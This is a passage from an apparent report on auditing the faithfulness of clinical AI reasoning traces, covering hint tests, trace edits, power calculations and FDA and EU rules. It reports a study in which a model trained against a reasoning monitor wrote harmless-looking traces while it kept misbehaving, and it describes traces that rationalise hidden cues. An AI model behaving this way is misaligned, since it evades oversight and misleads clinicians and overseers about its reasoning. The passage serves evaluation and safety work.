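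| It is stable | The same answer to each case over repeated runs and harmless rewordings | A steady average score |
| Its reasoning is plausible | Blind ratings by the people who will read it | A few chosen examples |
| It discloses what influenced it | Hint tests with a control and enough hint-following cases | Longer traces |
| Its reasoning is faithful | Changes to the stated reasons alter the answer, changes to unstated details do not, and the answer follows edits to the trace | Any rating of the text alone |

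### Comparing the model before and after training

The audit should compare the model after reinforcement fine-tuning with the copy saved immediately before it, because a comparison with the original base model would also include the effects of any supervised fine-tuning. Both models should answer the same cases, several times each, with the same instructions, including any instruction to reason.

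The cases must be new to both models, which rules out most public exam questions. Hospital records are also closer to the intended use. Alaa and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that a leading model's correctness on exam questions only weakly predicted its correctness on real clinical cases.

The auditor should set the measures and passing scores in advance, and check whether the training reward included any score for the reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues that added a monitor of the reasoning trace to the reward. The model learned to write harmless-looking traces while it continued to misbehave, so after such training, a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence that the process behind it was harmless.

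A claim about the training method needs evidence from several training runs, since Zhao and colleagues found that results can vary widely between repeats. A single run can support a claim only about the model it produced.

The auditor should then repeat the comparison on data from another institution, using the same list of diagnoses and labelling rules at both sites where possible. Otherwise a difference in labels can look like a failure to transfer, which was part of the problem with the ChexReason results.

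### Testing the reasoning

The auditor then edits the cases. In the invented chest-pain question, making the two arm pressures equal and the X-ray normal should change the diagnosis. The auditor should make these edits separately and together, because either finding alone might be enough to support the original diagnosis. Replacing "surgeon" with "cardiologist" should change nothing. Repeated runs of the unedited question show how often the answer changes by chance.

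Jiang and colleagues describe a benchmark, MamaBench, that could serve as a model for such edits. It has 217 pairs of case descriptions in maternal and child health, and each pair differs in one clinical detail that changes the correct diagnosis. For scans, the equivalent is to swap in one image with the opposite label and one with the same label.

Shortcuts that nobody suspects are harder to test for. One easy way to find candidates is to train a simple classifier to predict the benchmark's answers from single words in the questions. If "surgeon" predicts dissection far better than a clinician would expect, the auditor should try changing that word in the questions.

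Next, the auditor should run hint tests with several types of cue and a control run without any cue. Barez and colleagues point out that a low disclosure rate indicates unfaithful reasoning, but a high one doesn't show that the other steps in the trace mattered or that the trace included every important cause. Traces also seem to mention hints in a prompt more often than rules the model learned in training, so the auditor should check whether traces ever cite the candidate shortcuts as reasons.

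An auditor can test whether the answer depends on the trace by making the model answer without one, cutting the trace short, or reversing a finding in it to see whether the answer changes to match. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the step mattered. Rewording the step without changing its meaning gives a partial control.

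If the weights are available, the auditor can suppress the internal features that represent a stated reason and compare the effect with that of suppressing other equally active features. This is the most demanding step. According to Barez and colleagues, detailed methods scale poorly, while less demanding ones such as probes give only coarse or correlational results. They suggest spreading the effort by training a verifier on pairs of traces, one that the model used and one that is merely plausible. Nobody knows yet whether such verifiers would learn a meaningful pattern.

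Finally, clinicians rate traces from both models without knowing which model wrote them. Their agreement should be corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If each rater calls 90 percent of traces sound, they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 85 percent gives a kappa of only 0.17. This correction also matters when language models do the rating. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 21 such judges in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points.

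An average rating can also hide dangerous omissions. Jiang and colleagues review another study in which models met 80 to 90 percent of the simple, low-stakes criteria in clinicians' scoring guides but only 32 to 42 percent of the safety-critical ones. They recommend capping the total score when a response misses a safety-critical item, so that good marks elsewhere can't make up for it.

### How many cases a hint test needs

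Suppose an auditor adds a wrong hint to 100 questions. The model follows the hint on 40 of them and discloses it in 20 of those 40 traces. The disclosure rate is 50 percent, and its uncertainty depends on the 40 cases, not the 100:

$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.5 \pm 0.15$$

The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 35 to 65 percent.

Comparing two models takes many more cases. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the disclosure rates before and after training, and $\bar{p}$ their average. The number of hint-following cases that each model needs is:

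$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 50 to 65 percent, $n$ is about 170. If the model follows 40 percent of hints, the auditor needs about 425 questions to get that many hint-following cases. With only 40 such cases per model, the chance of detecting the same rise is about one in four.

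If training makes the model better at resisting hints, auditing the trained model takes more questions. If it follows the hint 20 percent of the time, collecting 170 cases would take 850 questions.

The disclosure rate can also get worse while the model becomes safer. Suppose the trained model follows 10 hints per 100 questions and discloses 4 of them. Its disclosure rate has fallen from 50 to 40 percent, but it now follows a wrong hint without disclosing it 6 times instead of 20. The auditor should report both figures.

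### When only an interface is available

A hospital that uses a model through a provider's interface can measure accuracy, stability and transfer. It can also edit cases, plant hints and ask clinicians to rate whatever the interface displays. But it can't inspect activations, and if the provider hides the reasoning trace, it can't cut or edit the trace to see whether the answer depends on it.

If the interface shows only a reasoning summary, a hint test measures whether the summary discloses the hint. When it doesn't, the auditor can't tell whether the trace omitted the hint too. The result still matters to a doctor, who will read only the summary, but it doesn't show whether the trace is faithful.

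An auditor who can't see the model's reasoning trace can ask the model to explain itself in its visible reply and edit that explanation, but it may differ from the hidden trace. To support a claim about the trace, the provider would have to run the tests itself or give an independent auditor access to the trace. The audit should also record the model's version, since the provider may update the model after the tests.

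### What a failed test still allows a developer to claim

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers and developers not treat a reasoning trace as sufficient for interpretability without further verification. They also recommend using rigorous methods to test whether the trace is faithful enough for the decisions that depend on it, and reporting the results alongside any claim of interpretability. They still favour using traces for communication and monitoring, but they do not specify which tests a given use requires or what result should count as a pass.

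They also distinguish three ways in which a trace can fail, because some failures leave it more useful than others.

| Failure | How to detect it | What one can still say |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation: a cue steers the answer, and the trace defends it on other grounds | Plant hints or reorder the options | The trace is actively misleading about the process |
| Silent error correction: the trace contains a mistake, but the answer is right | Read the trace for inconsistencies | The trace is partly useful, though its route to the answer may be wrong |
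| Latent shortcut: the model uses a route that the trace leaves out | Examine the model's internals | The trace is useful if validated, because it is incomplete and not false |

The verdict on latent shortcuts is too lenient for some cases. It fits the model that added 36 and 59 if the calculation the model described contributed to the sum alongside the lookup it left out. In the hypothetical chest-pain case, the cited findings had no effect, so the trace is as misleading as one that hides a planted hint. An auditor who suspects that the word "surgeon" matters can detect this shortcut by changing the word, without access to the model's internals.

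### What existing rubrics cover

A developer may offer a high score on a clinical reasoning rubric as evidence of faithfulness. Jiang and colleagues reviewed the available instruments in October 2026 and concluded that faithfulness was the least covered of six aspects of clinical reasoning.

Most of the instruments assess the text. R-IDEA, which medical educators developed for doctors' admission notes, scores how well the writer summarises the case and explains the diagnosis. HealthBench scores a model's answers against physicians' criteria. MedR-Bench compares a model's reasoning on 1,453 cases with reference reasoning from published case reports. None of these can show whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

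Jiang and colleagues identified only one clinical test of faithfulness, the ablation by Afolabi and colleagues. They describe it as removing reasoning steps, but it removed only the passages of the question that those steps quoted.

The review also omits several relevant studies, including the hint tests in *MedOmni-45°* and the concept deletions by Bolla and colleagues. The omissions are unsurprising, because a single reviewer screened the sources and did not keep a complete search log. These studies make the gap somewhat narrower than the review suggests, but they also relied largely on exam-style questions. Jiang and colleagues were looking for a test of free-text reasoning over a patient's records as they build up, and they still lack one. They recommend measuring faithfulness in a separate experiment instead of adding it to a rubric.

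### What regulators require

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how developers can meet this condition in its current, nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

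The FDA recommends that developers state the intended use and users, identify the medical information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data.

The FDA comes closest to addressing faithfulness when it writes that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient will help professionals. If a program matches patients to a guideline, displaying the rule shows what the program did. A language model's trace may not match the computation that produced the answer, and the FDA's recommendations for this condition do not include testing whether it does. A developer could follow them and still display a trace that omits the word "surgeon".

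Many models that developers call interpretable would not qualify for the exemption anyway. Software that analyses medical images still counts as a device. So does software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. A model that diagnoses sudden chest pain in an emergency department would therefore not qualify, however good its explanations were.

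In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no change in policy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by the consultancy Innolitics, lists ten things developers might test, including false confidence, settling on a diagnosis too soon, and stability when the user rephrases a question. The list does not include whether the stated reasoning produced the answer. Formal guidance may be months or years away, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

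The European Union's AI Act has a broader transparency duty. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. The article does not require evidence that an explanation is faithful, though a regulator could reasonably argue that an unfaithful explanation does not help anyone interpret the output.

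This duty does not yet apply to AI in medical devices, because the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations for such products until 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, adds that further legislation may limit some of these requirements where they overlap with product-specific rules, including those for medical devices.

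### Whether good outcomes are enough

A developer could object that a full audit costs too much and that hospitals need models that work, whether or not anyone can explain them. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they help. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) also describes a trade-off between how rigorous an evaluation is and how practical and scalable it is.

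Some of the audit is cheap, however. Running 425 questions with and without a hint on two models takes 1,700 responses. At 2,000 tokens per response and $10 per million tokens, that costs about $34. If two people each spent two minutes per trace on the 340 hint-following traces, they would need about 23 hours in total. The objection applies more to clinicians' ratings, and especially to work on a model's internals, which needs specialists.

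For some uses, validated outcomes may be enough. If a doctor can check each output in seconds, or if an error would do little harm, a hospital may need only evidence that the model performs well in its own setting. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper describes a similar approach, in which the FDA would match the evidence to the risk. The options range from tests on past cases to prospective studies, and the FDA would not require a prospective study for every device.

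Outcome studies cover only the conditions under which researchers ran them, so they can miss a shortcut that fails when conditions change. If a hospital tested the invented model while a surgeon handled every suspected dissection, the results would look excellent until the hospital began sending these patients to a cardiologist first. Monitoring might catch the problem, but only after some patients had received the wrong diagnosis.

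Even where outcomes are enough, they support only a claim about performance. A developer who considers testing the reasoning too expensive can leave out the claim that it is interpretable.

### Wording a supported claim

The examples below use invented figures to show what a developer could fairly write at three strengths of evidence. Each names the task and the measurement, and none uses "interpretable" or "clinically consistent" alone, because a reader could not tell from those words what the developer had tested.

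With benchmark scores and visible reasoning only:

> Fine-tuning raised accuracy on 500 unseen exam questions from 70 to 76 percent (95% interval for the gain: 2 to 10 points). The model writes out reasoning before it answers. We have not tested whether this reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers.

With hint tests and trace edits before and after training:

> We added wrong hints to 425 exam questions. The models before and after training each followed the hint 170 times. The traces disclosed the hint in 50 percent of these cases before training and 65 percent after it (95% interval for the rise: 5 to 25 points). When we reversed a key finding in the trace, the answer changed to match in 60 percent of cases for both models. Training made the traces more informative about these hints, but they still omit many of them, and we do not know what else they omit.

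With the same tests at other hospitals, internal interventions and blind ratings:

We repeated the tests on records from two hospitals that supplied no training data and got similar results. Suppressing the internal features for a finding that the trace cited changed the diagnosis in 48 percent of cases, up from 35 percent before training. Suppressing equally active features that the trace did not cite changed the diagnosis in 9 percent of cases both before and after training. Clinicians who did not know which model they were rating judged 81 percent of the trained model's traces medically correct, compared with 74 percent before training. On these records, the findings cited in the trace are a better guide to what affects the diagnosis than they were before training, but the trace can still omit important causes.
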